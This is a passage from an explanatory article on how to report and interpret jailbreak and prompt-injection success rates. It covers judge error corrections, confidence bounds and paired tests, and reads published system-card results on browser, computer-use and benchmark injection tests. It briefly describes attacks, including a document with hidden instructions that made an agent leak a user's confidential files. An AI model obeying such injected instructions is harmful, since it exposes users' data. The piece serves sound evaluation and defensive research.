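This disagreement could mean that the Qwen3 judge wrongly flagged 56 harmless DeepInception responses or that the classifier missed 56 real successes. Both may also have made mistakes, or they may have applied different definitions of success, since a harmful plan inside a story could count under one definition and not under another. Matching rates wouldn't show that the judges were right, because two judges can make the same mistakes or flag different responses and still report equal totals. To find the errors, researchers need independent human labels for the individual responses and a clear definition of success.

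Nguyen and colleagues read 50 final responses from Vicuna to the translation attack, and 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, so it clearly overstates this attack's success rate if success means useful help. But the keyword-matching error doesn't validate the 2.7% figure, because nobody had independently checked the Qwen3 judge in this setting, and the same model had also helped write or select prompts for two of the other attacks. The study covered only three small models, and the full experiment ran once.

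### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If testers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the misclassification formula for the true rate:

estimated α = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, it corrects an observed attack success rate of 1.89% to 1%.

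Near zero, the estimate can be negative. If the same judge reports no successes against A, the estimate is (0 − 1%) / 0.89, or −1.1%. This can easily happen by chance, since a judge with a 1% FPR will report no successes in 37% of tests in which 100 attacks all fail. Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did in a study of reviews of scientific papers. A zero produced this way means only that the judge reported fewer successes than expected from its FPR alone.

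A very negative corrected estimate suggests that the error rates used in the correction don't match the judge's error rates on the data. If a judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, its expected measured ASR can't be below its FPR. Maple and colleagues report that language-model judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. Yet their evaluator labelled only 11.08% of the benchmark's responses unsafe without a jailbreak, so its FPR on those responses was probably no more than about 11%. If a separate validation set had given an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 0.9, the correction would have turned 11.08% into −13%, probably because the validation responses were harder to label than those in the benchmark.

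The correction therefore needs error rates measured on responses like those in the test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the judge errs equally on each. The correction also divides by the difference between TPR and FPR, so it becomes unstable when they are close. For Gao's weakest judge, the difference is only about 0.05, which multiplies any error in the observed ASR by about 19.

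Gao proposes a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. Precision depends on how common harmful responses are, so a value measured on a validation set doesn't carry over to a test where the true rate is near zero. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 0.835 on a set where 45% of responses were harmful. With the same error rates and a true rate of 1%, the reported ASR would be about 16.8%, and multiplying by 0.835 would only lower it to 14%.

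### The judge's own uncertainty

Testers estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of human labels, and this uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues add it to the uncertainty from the test itself. With n attempts, m₀ human-labelled harmless responses and m₁ human-labelled harmful ones, the squared standard error is approximately

[ ASR (1 − ASR) / n + (1 − α)² FPR (1 − FPR) / m₀ + α² TPR (1 − TPR) / m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

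As α approaches zero, the TPR term vanishes and the FPR term remains. If testers estimate an FPR of 1% from 500 harmless responses, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about one percentage point, even with millions of attack attempts. Testers would have to label about 48,000 harmless responses to reduce the margin to 0.1 points.

If the judge flags none of 100 harmless responses, the formula treats its FPR as exactly zero, which is the zero-width interval problem again. By the rule of three, the FPR could be almost 3%, and all three apparent successes against B could be false. Lee and colleagues avoid the zero-width interval by adding one correct and one incorrect label to each group of human-labelled responses before calculating the interval.

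When the observed rate is zero, bounding the true rate from above requires only the judge's TPR, because false positives can only raise the apparent rate. If the judge recognised 90 of 100 harmful responses, the exact 97.5% lower limit for its TPR is 82.4%. The 97.5% upper bound on A's apparent rate is 3.62%, and dividing this by 82.4% gives an upper bound of 4.4% on A's true rate. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of error, so the combined bound has at least 95% confidence.

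Testers who know nothing about a judge's true positive rate (TPR) can't set a useful bound on the true rate of problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a judge that monitored customer-service transactions and recognised only about a fifth of problems. When such a judge finds no problems, reweighting its labels can't recover the true rate, so people have to label some of the data.

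### Checking responses by hand

When apparent successes are rare, people can review all of them. This removes the judge's false positives if the reviewers are right, but it doesn't find successes the judge missed, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of the apparent failures.

Suppose a judge flags 20 of 10,000 responses as harmful and reviewers confirm ten, so the confirmed rate is 0.1%. The reviewers then read 100 of the 9,980 unflagged responses and find none harmful. At 95% confidence, up to 2.95% of the unflagged responses could still be harmful, or 294 missed successes, almost 30 times the number confirmed. To lower that bound to 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 unflagged responses and find none harmful.

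In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), reviewers read all 464 responses to automated attacks that GPT-4o had flagged and a random 100 that it had not. They found no harmful responses among the 100, which the paper reports as a false-negative rate of 0.0%. But that result is also compatible with almost 3% of the unflagged responses being harmful.

Reviewers can find misses faster by focusing on suspicious failures, such as responses that scored just below the judge's threshold or that another judge flagged. In the example, suppose 480 of the apparent failures are suspicious. Reviewers read all of them and find six real successes, then read a random 300 of the other 9,500 and find none. That raises the known total to 16, but as many as 94 successes could remain among the other 9,500, so the upper bound on the harmful share of all 10,000 responses is about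 1.1%. Reviewers still need the random sample because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from responses that look safe.

Human labels contain mistakes too. Timm and colleagues had people label 100 random responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which attacks rarely jailbroke. The labellers marked five GPT-5.5 responses as successful jailbreaks, all of which the automated judge had missed. In a second round, reviewers who did not know the earlier labels rejected all five, so the human estimate fell from 5% to zero. The reviewers relabelled only responses where the first labeller and the judge disagreed, so any mistakes that both had made remained. Neither model had any confirmed jailbreaks after the audit, so it couldn't measure how often the judge misses harmful responses from them. The 24% miss rate comes entirely from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

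### The best of many responses

A k-attempt rate gives the judge k chances per request to make a false positive. If none of the responses is harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − FPR)^k, where FPR is the judge's false positive rate per response.

| FPR per response | 1 response | 50 responses | 392 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 98% |
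| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 3.8% |

Nguyen and colleagues give the 39.5% figure as an illustration. The inflation is smaller if the judge's mistakes cluster on certain requests, but it can still be large even when the FPR for a single response seems negligible. Inflation also affects attacks that generate many responses and keep the highest-scoring one, since that response may have the highest score only because of a judge error. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the judge on the whole procedure, including the selection step.

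In their experiment with 100 responses to each unchanged request, the manual check gave a success rate of 42%, compared with 50% from the Qwen3 judge, 80% from the classifier and 100% from keyword matching. If the manual figure is right and the Qwen3 judge missed none of those successes, it wrongly counted four of the other 29 requests as successes. If its errors are independent, a false positive rate of only 0.15% per response would be enough to produce that result over 100 responses.

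Requiring many successes has the opposite effect. Timm and colleagues counted a jailbreak as "universal" only if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, or 54 of 72. With an FPR of 2.3%, false positives alone would almost never reach that threshold, but missed successes can keep a real jailbreak below it. At the judge's measured error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 85% of requests would appear to work on about 65% and would usually not count.

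## Reading a published near-zero result

Developers publish many of their near-zero results in system cards, the safety and capability reports released with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) includes a test in which no prompt injection succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. The result led to headlines such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

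In each scenario, an AI agent working in a web browser views content that contains a malicious instruction, so a scenario is the equivalent of a request in a jailbreak test. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks and had ten attempts per scenario, or 1,290 for each version of the model. A program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked.

Anthropic ran the models in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, first without safeguards and then with "auto mode". Auto mode uses probes to inspect incoming content for injected instructions and a classifier to block potentially dangerous actions.

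| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with thinking | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, without thinking | 4.30% | 15 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8, with thinking | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8, without thinking | 17.8% | 60 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
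| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 1.01% | 7 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5, with thinking | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Anthropic gives both denominators, which many papers don't, but it gives no confidence intervals for any of its prompt-injection results. It notes in the table captions that it highlighted the best scores without accounting for the margin of error. In a separate computer-use test, one attack success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic switched on the probes. Anthropic points out that this was one extra success in 2,800 attempts and can't be distinguished from noise.

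### How high the true rate could be

If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the exact upper bound for 0 successes in 129 scenarios is 2.3%. The attackers had ten attempts at each scenario, so this bounds the ten-attempt success rate for similar scenarios. An attacker who made 200 attempts at each scenario could succeed more often.

The upper bound on the success rate of a single attempt depends on how strongly successes cluster. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, it would be 0.23%. The results without safeguards suggest that they are far from independent. About 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios, where 44% of attempts worked.

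The within-scenario correlation was between about 0.36 and 0.83, depending on how the 48 successes were divided among the 11 scenarios. The 1,290 attempts therefore carried about as much information as 150 to 310 independent ones. Attacks on auto mode may cluster differently, and a test with no successes can't show how.

| Assumption about the attempts | Upper bound on the average rate per attempt |
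|---|---|
| All 1,290 are independent | 0.23% |
| Clustered as they were without safeguards, with a beta distribution | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| Attempts in the same scenario always have the same result | 2.3% |

With auto mode on, none of the 6,450 attempts against the five versions of Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 succeeded. The larger number of attempts doesn't lower the 2.3% bound for Opus 5, because every model faced the same 129 scenarios.

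Opus 4.8 had one successful attack in each of its two tests with auto mode, while Opus 5 had none. That difference gives a McNemar p-value of 1, so these results provide no real evidence that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 when both use auto mode.

### Comparing the zero with 3.70%

The 3.70% reported for Opus 5 without safeguards is a share of attempts, while "zero across 129 scenarios" is a count of scenarios. The comparable figure without safeguards is 11 of 129 scenarios, or 8.5%, with a Wilson interval of 4.8% to 14.6%.

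Auto mode's benefit on similar scenarios is larger than chance would explain. Attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios with auto mode off and in none with it on, so all 11 count as disagreements in its favour, and the exact McNemar p-value is 0.001. Without thinking, there were 15 such scenarios, and the p-value is below 0.0001.

The size of the benefit is much less certain. If we treat the two tests as independent, the exact method gives a lower limit of about 2.5 for the ratio of the scenario rates, with no upper limit. Counting the 48 successful attempts as independent would raise the lower limit to about 12.5.

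Neither figure describes every Cowork user. Anthropic notes that Cowork never runs without safeguards, because the probes are on even when auto mode is off. The browser results don't include a test with only the probes on, so they don't show how large the risk is for users who rely on the probes alone.

With thinking enabled and no safeguards, attackers broke 81 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Opus 5. They therefore broke at least 70 scenarios against Opus 4.8 that they didn't break against Opus 5, which is very strong evidence that Opus 5 is more robust on this kind of scenario.

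The comparison with Sonnet 5 is harder. Anthropic calls Sonnet 5 its strongest model in this test without safeguards, and its success rate per attempt is much lower, at 0.93% versus 3.70%. The difference is less clear when counting scenarios. With thinking, the scenario counts are 9 and 11, and the McNemar p-value is at least 0.5 however the two sets overlap. Without thinking, the counts are 7 and 15, and the p-value is between 0.008 and 0.13, depending on the overlap. Sonnet 5's rate is lower mainly because attacks rarely worked more than once in the same scenario. Testing whether that advantage would carry over to new scenarios requires the number of successes in each tested scenario, which Anthropic did not publish.

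Similar problems affect comparisons between sets of safeguards. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 with new safeguards outperformed Opus 4.5 with the previous ones. In an earlier browser test, attacks had succeeded in three of 389 scenarios (0.77%) against the first combination and four (1.03%) against the second. On Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded in three scenarios with the new safeguards and one with the old. Neither difference is close to statistically significant. Anthropic had a better-supported reason to switch, since the new safeguards produced 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic.

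### Which Gray Swan comparisons hold up

The Opus 5 card also compares models from several developers on the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. Gray Swan built the benchmark with Anthropic, other developers, and government AI institutes in the UK and the US. Participants in a red-teaming competition attacked frontier models in 28 scenarios, and the benchmark uses 1,130 of their attacks.

Anthropic reports that the attack success rate fell from 0.5% for Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5 on one attempt, and from 5.5% to 2.0% within 15 attempts. It describes Meta's Muse Spark as more than eight times as vulnerable as Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol as ten times as vulnerable. Schneier on Security repeated these claims a week later without a margin of error.

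Anthropic doesn't state how many times it ran each attack. If it ran each one once, 0.2% would be two successes and 0.5% would be six, and Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.29 even if the attempts were independent. With many more runs, the difference in one-attempt success rates could be significant for these 28 scenarios, but it might still not hold for new scenarios.

The 15-attempt rates may add little independent evidence. A rate of 2.0% is probably an average of the estimated chance of success in each scenario. It can't be the share of scenarios broken, because one scenario in 28 is already 3.6%. Suppose each scenario has about 40 attacks, each run once, and an attacker draws 15 of them at random with replacement. Two successful attacks would then give an average of 1.9% if they were in the same scenario and 2.3% if they were in different ones. So two successes could account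 for both of Opus 5's figures.

A cautious calculation doesn't require the number of runs. Each scenario's chance of success lies between 0 and 1, so these chances can't vary more than yes-or-no results with the same average. Treating each rate as if it came from 28 yes-or-no trials therefore allows for the largest possible variation between scenarios. Newcombe's method then gives these intervals for the difference from Opus 5.

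| Model | Rate within 15 attempts | Difference from Opus 5's 2.0% | Cautious 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 3.5 points | −10.5 to 18.5 points |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | 14.5 points | −1.9 to 32.1 points |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 18.0 points | 0.9 to 36.1 points |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 28.4 points | 9.2 to 47.0 points |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 41.9 points | 20.7 to 60.0 points |

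Even with this calculation, the intervals for Opus 5's advantage over Terra and Luna exclude zero. The interval for its advantage over Sol barely excludes zero, and the one for Muse Spark includes it. These intervals don't account for the pairing of scenarios and are probably too wide, so Opus 5 may well be better than Muse Spark too. The improvement over Opus 4.8 is the least certain on this benchmark, although the browser test strongly supports it.

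The ratios between success rates are much less reliable than the direction of the differences. If each attack had been run once, about 35 would have succeeded against Sol and two against Opus 5. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 4 to 73, even before allowing for clustering. The ratio also depends on the number of attempts. Sol's rate is ten times Opus 5's within 15 attempts, but about 15 times on one attempt. Because Anthropic rounded Opus 5's one-attempt rate to 0.2%, the one-attempt ratio could be from 12 to 21 even before sampling error.

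Anthropic tested the Claude models without additional safeguards, but the results for rival models come from their public services, which may have included such safeguards. If so, the comparison understates how much more robust Opus 5 itself is.

Results from the other developers don't settle these questions, because their published figures can't be converted into a success rate on the IPI benchmark. VentureBeat compared what four companies had published by the time of Opus 4.8. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for resistance to known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to other services. Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks.

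Opus 5's lead over other models may also be out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the same benchmark.

### Attacks that nobody sampled

All these intervals allow for chance in which scenarios and responses the testers sampled. They would also cover new attacks if testers could sample at random from everything future attackers will try. Testers can't do that, so a bound of 2.3% applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

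In the computer-use test discussed earlier, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, which gave a 19% upper bound on its attack success rate at 200 attempts. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger version of Shade, the attacker in that test.

| Model, with extended thinking and no safeguards | Original attacker, 1 attempt | Original attacker, 200 attempts | Stronger attacker, 1 attempt | Stronger attacker, 200 attempts |
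|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 17.8% | 78.6% |

With the stronger attacker, the 200-attempt attack success rate for Opus 4.5 was about four times the upper bound from the first test. The earlier calculation was correct, but it covered only the first attacker. More attempts by that attacker would have lowered the bound without revealing the weakness to the stronger one.

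#### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses the same prepared attacks on every model. This makes it easy to repeat and makes models easier to compare, but a developer can block the known attacks while leaving the model open to small variations. Anthropic warns in both cards that fixed datasets can give a false sense of security.

In an adaptive test, the attacker chooses each new attempt based on how the model responded to earlier ones. The attacker may be a person, a search program or both. Adaptive tests are closer to what a determined adversary would do, but their results depend on the attacker's skill, budget and access, so a zero success rate from a weak attacker is little evidence of robustness.

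Tests also differ in which system the attacker adapts to. In the coding test in the Opus 5 card, Gray Swan's attacker practised on earlier models, then made 200 attempts on Opus 5 in each of the same 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios when Opus 5 used thinking. In the computer-use test, the attacker was optimised directly on the 14 test scenarios and succeeded in one. For the browser test, Anthropic doesn't specify whether the red-teamers could study auto mode and adjust their attacks to it. That detail would affect how to interpret the zero more than another thousand attempts would.

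Adaptive tests can also overstate the danger. Anthropic describes its own adaptive tests as deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up and are easier to detect when they make repeated attempts.

#### Attacks chosen because they transfer

Anthropic selected the 1,130 indirect prompt injection attacks because they transferred well between the models that participants had targeted, so they are probably stronger than a typical attack from the same pool. But this selection leaves out attacks that exploit a weakness of only one model, and those may be the most dangerous for that model.

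The selection can favour newer models. The benchmark dates from the first quarter of 2026, so participants could not search for weaknesses specific to Opus 5, which came out in July. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, was one of the competition's targets, so the pool includes attacks that people developed against it, and Anthropic warns that Gemini's results are not directly comparable with the others. A low rate on this benchmark is good evidence that known attacks don't transfer to Opus 5, but weaker evidence that attacks designed for it would fail.

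#### A different setting or a different test

VentureBeat pointed out another contrast in the Opus 4.6 card. In a coding environment, 200 attempts per scenario produced no successes, even without safeguards. In a graphical environment, where the agent operates a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. VentureBeat described this as moving the same attack from one setting to the other.

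However, the 17.8% came from a stronger attacker that Gray Swan had developed for the graphical test. With the original attacker, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was 0% in the graphical environment too. The two results therefore differ in both setting and attacker, and the published results don't show how much of the gap is due to the setting. The 0% in the coding test is also less precise than it looks. The other rates in that test are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 scenarios, and the upper bound for 0 of 40 is 7.2%.

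Comparing results from different cards can be misleading if the test has changed. With thinking and without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 2.1% of browser scenarios against Opus 4.6 in February and 8.5% against Opus 5 in July. Between the two cards, Anthropic replaced 389 scenarios with 129 curated ones and changed the attacks, so the higher rate doesn't show that Opus 5 is less robust.

The reported rate for a single model can change between editions of a benchmark. On Gray Swan's older Agent Red Teaming benchmark, the reported rate for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts was 63%, but the Opus 4.6 card gives 16.5% for the same model. Anthropic says it had helped correct grading errors in the benchmark and had stopped reporting attacks in which the user is the attacker. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed to the fall, and an interval around the original 63% would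 not have accounted for either change.

### Two views of a zero

Security researchers often look for a single working attack. Even after many failed attempts, one success refutes a developer's claim that nobody can jailbreak a model, so failures alone can't prove the claim. Schneier on Security takes a version of this position on prompt injection, arguing that it is impossible to prevent in the general case, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader of the post disagreed that prevention is impossible, replying that other model architectures might be able to achieve it.

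On this view, a success rate is a poor guide to the damage attackers can do, because it averages over many attacks and the damage may come from the best one. Attackers can search privately for an attack that works and then use it repeatedly. Anthropic similarly points out that one malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page.

A vulnerability in Cowork shows the value of this approach. VentureBeat reports that, days after Cowork's launch, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor showed that a document with hidden instructions could make Cowork leak a user's confidential files. The attack worked with both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5. Anthropic could see from this demonstration that it had something to fix, without knowing the success rate over a thousand documents.

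The argument for measuring attack success rates is that nearly every system has some weakness, so knowing that one exists doesn't help anyone choose between systems or tell whether a new defence works. In the browser test without safeguards, attackers broke 81 scenarios with Opus 4.8 and 11 with Opus 5. A company that must use one of the two has good reason to care about that difference. VentureBeat argues that security teams can make such decisions using rates published for each setting and number of attempts. It advises them to ask every vendor for the same figures and to commission independent tests.

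A score of zero is less useful for comparing robustness than a low rate above zero. Once several models score zero, the test can't rank them or show whether the next model is more robust. Anthropic retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark for this reason, after its models had stayed at or near the best possible score for several releases.

One successful attack disproves the claim that a model "cannot be jailbroken", but not the claim that "fewer than 3% of these requests succeed on one attempt", which allows for some successes. It would still be misleading for a developer to present the second claim as evidence that users are protected from an attacker who can keep searching. A well-funded adaptive test tells readers more about that risk than a narrower confidence interval from a fixed set of attacks.

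### A model results entry

Most of the difficulties with the published results come from missing details, which a short entry can supply. The next table shows such an entry for models A and B. It includes some details that the running example left open, such as who checked the judge and where the attack came from.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Systems | Models A and B, with exact version names and test dates; no added safeguards |
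| Requests | The same 100 for both models, drawn at random from a named test set |
| Attempts | One per request on each model; the testers fixed the number in advance |
| Successes | A: 0 of 100 requests; B: 3 of 100 requests |
| Attack success rate | A: below 3%; B: 3% (0.6% to 8.5%) |
| Interval method | A: exact one-sided 95% upper bound; B: two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
| Paired test | Three requests succeeded only against B and none only against A; exact McNemar p = 0.25 |
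| Difference, B minus A | −1.3 to 7.2 percentage points (95% Bonett-Price interval) |
| Judge error | The judge recognised 90 of 100 known harmful responses; allowing for misses, A's rate is below 4.4%. Two people confirmed the three successes against B |
| Attack source | One published jailbreak, chosen before the test and not adapted to either model |
| Data | Results for every request, with the judge's labels |

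The entry gives A's rate as "below 3%" because readers could easily mistake "0%" for the true rate. The upper bound also reflects how many requests were tested. It would fall to "below 0.3%" after 1,000 requests without a success, whereas "0%" would look the same after ten requests as after 10,000. If there is room for only one line, "below 3% (0 of 100 requests, one attempt each)" still lets a reader recalculate the bound.

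The same format works for Opus 5's browser result, which would read "below 2.3% of scenarios within ten attempts (0 of 129, auto mode on)". The attack source would need its own line, stating whether the red-teamers could practise against auto mode beforehand.
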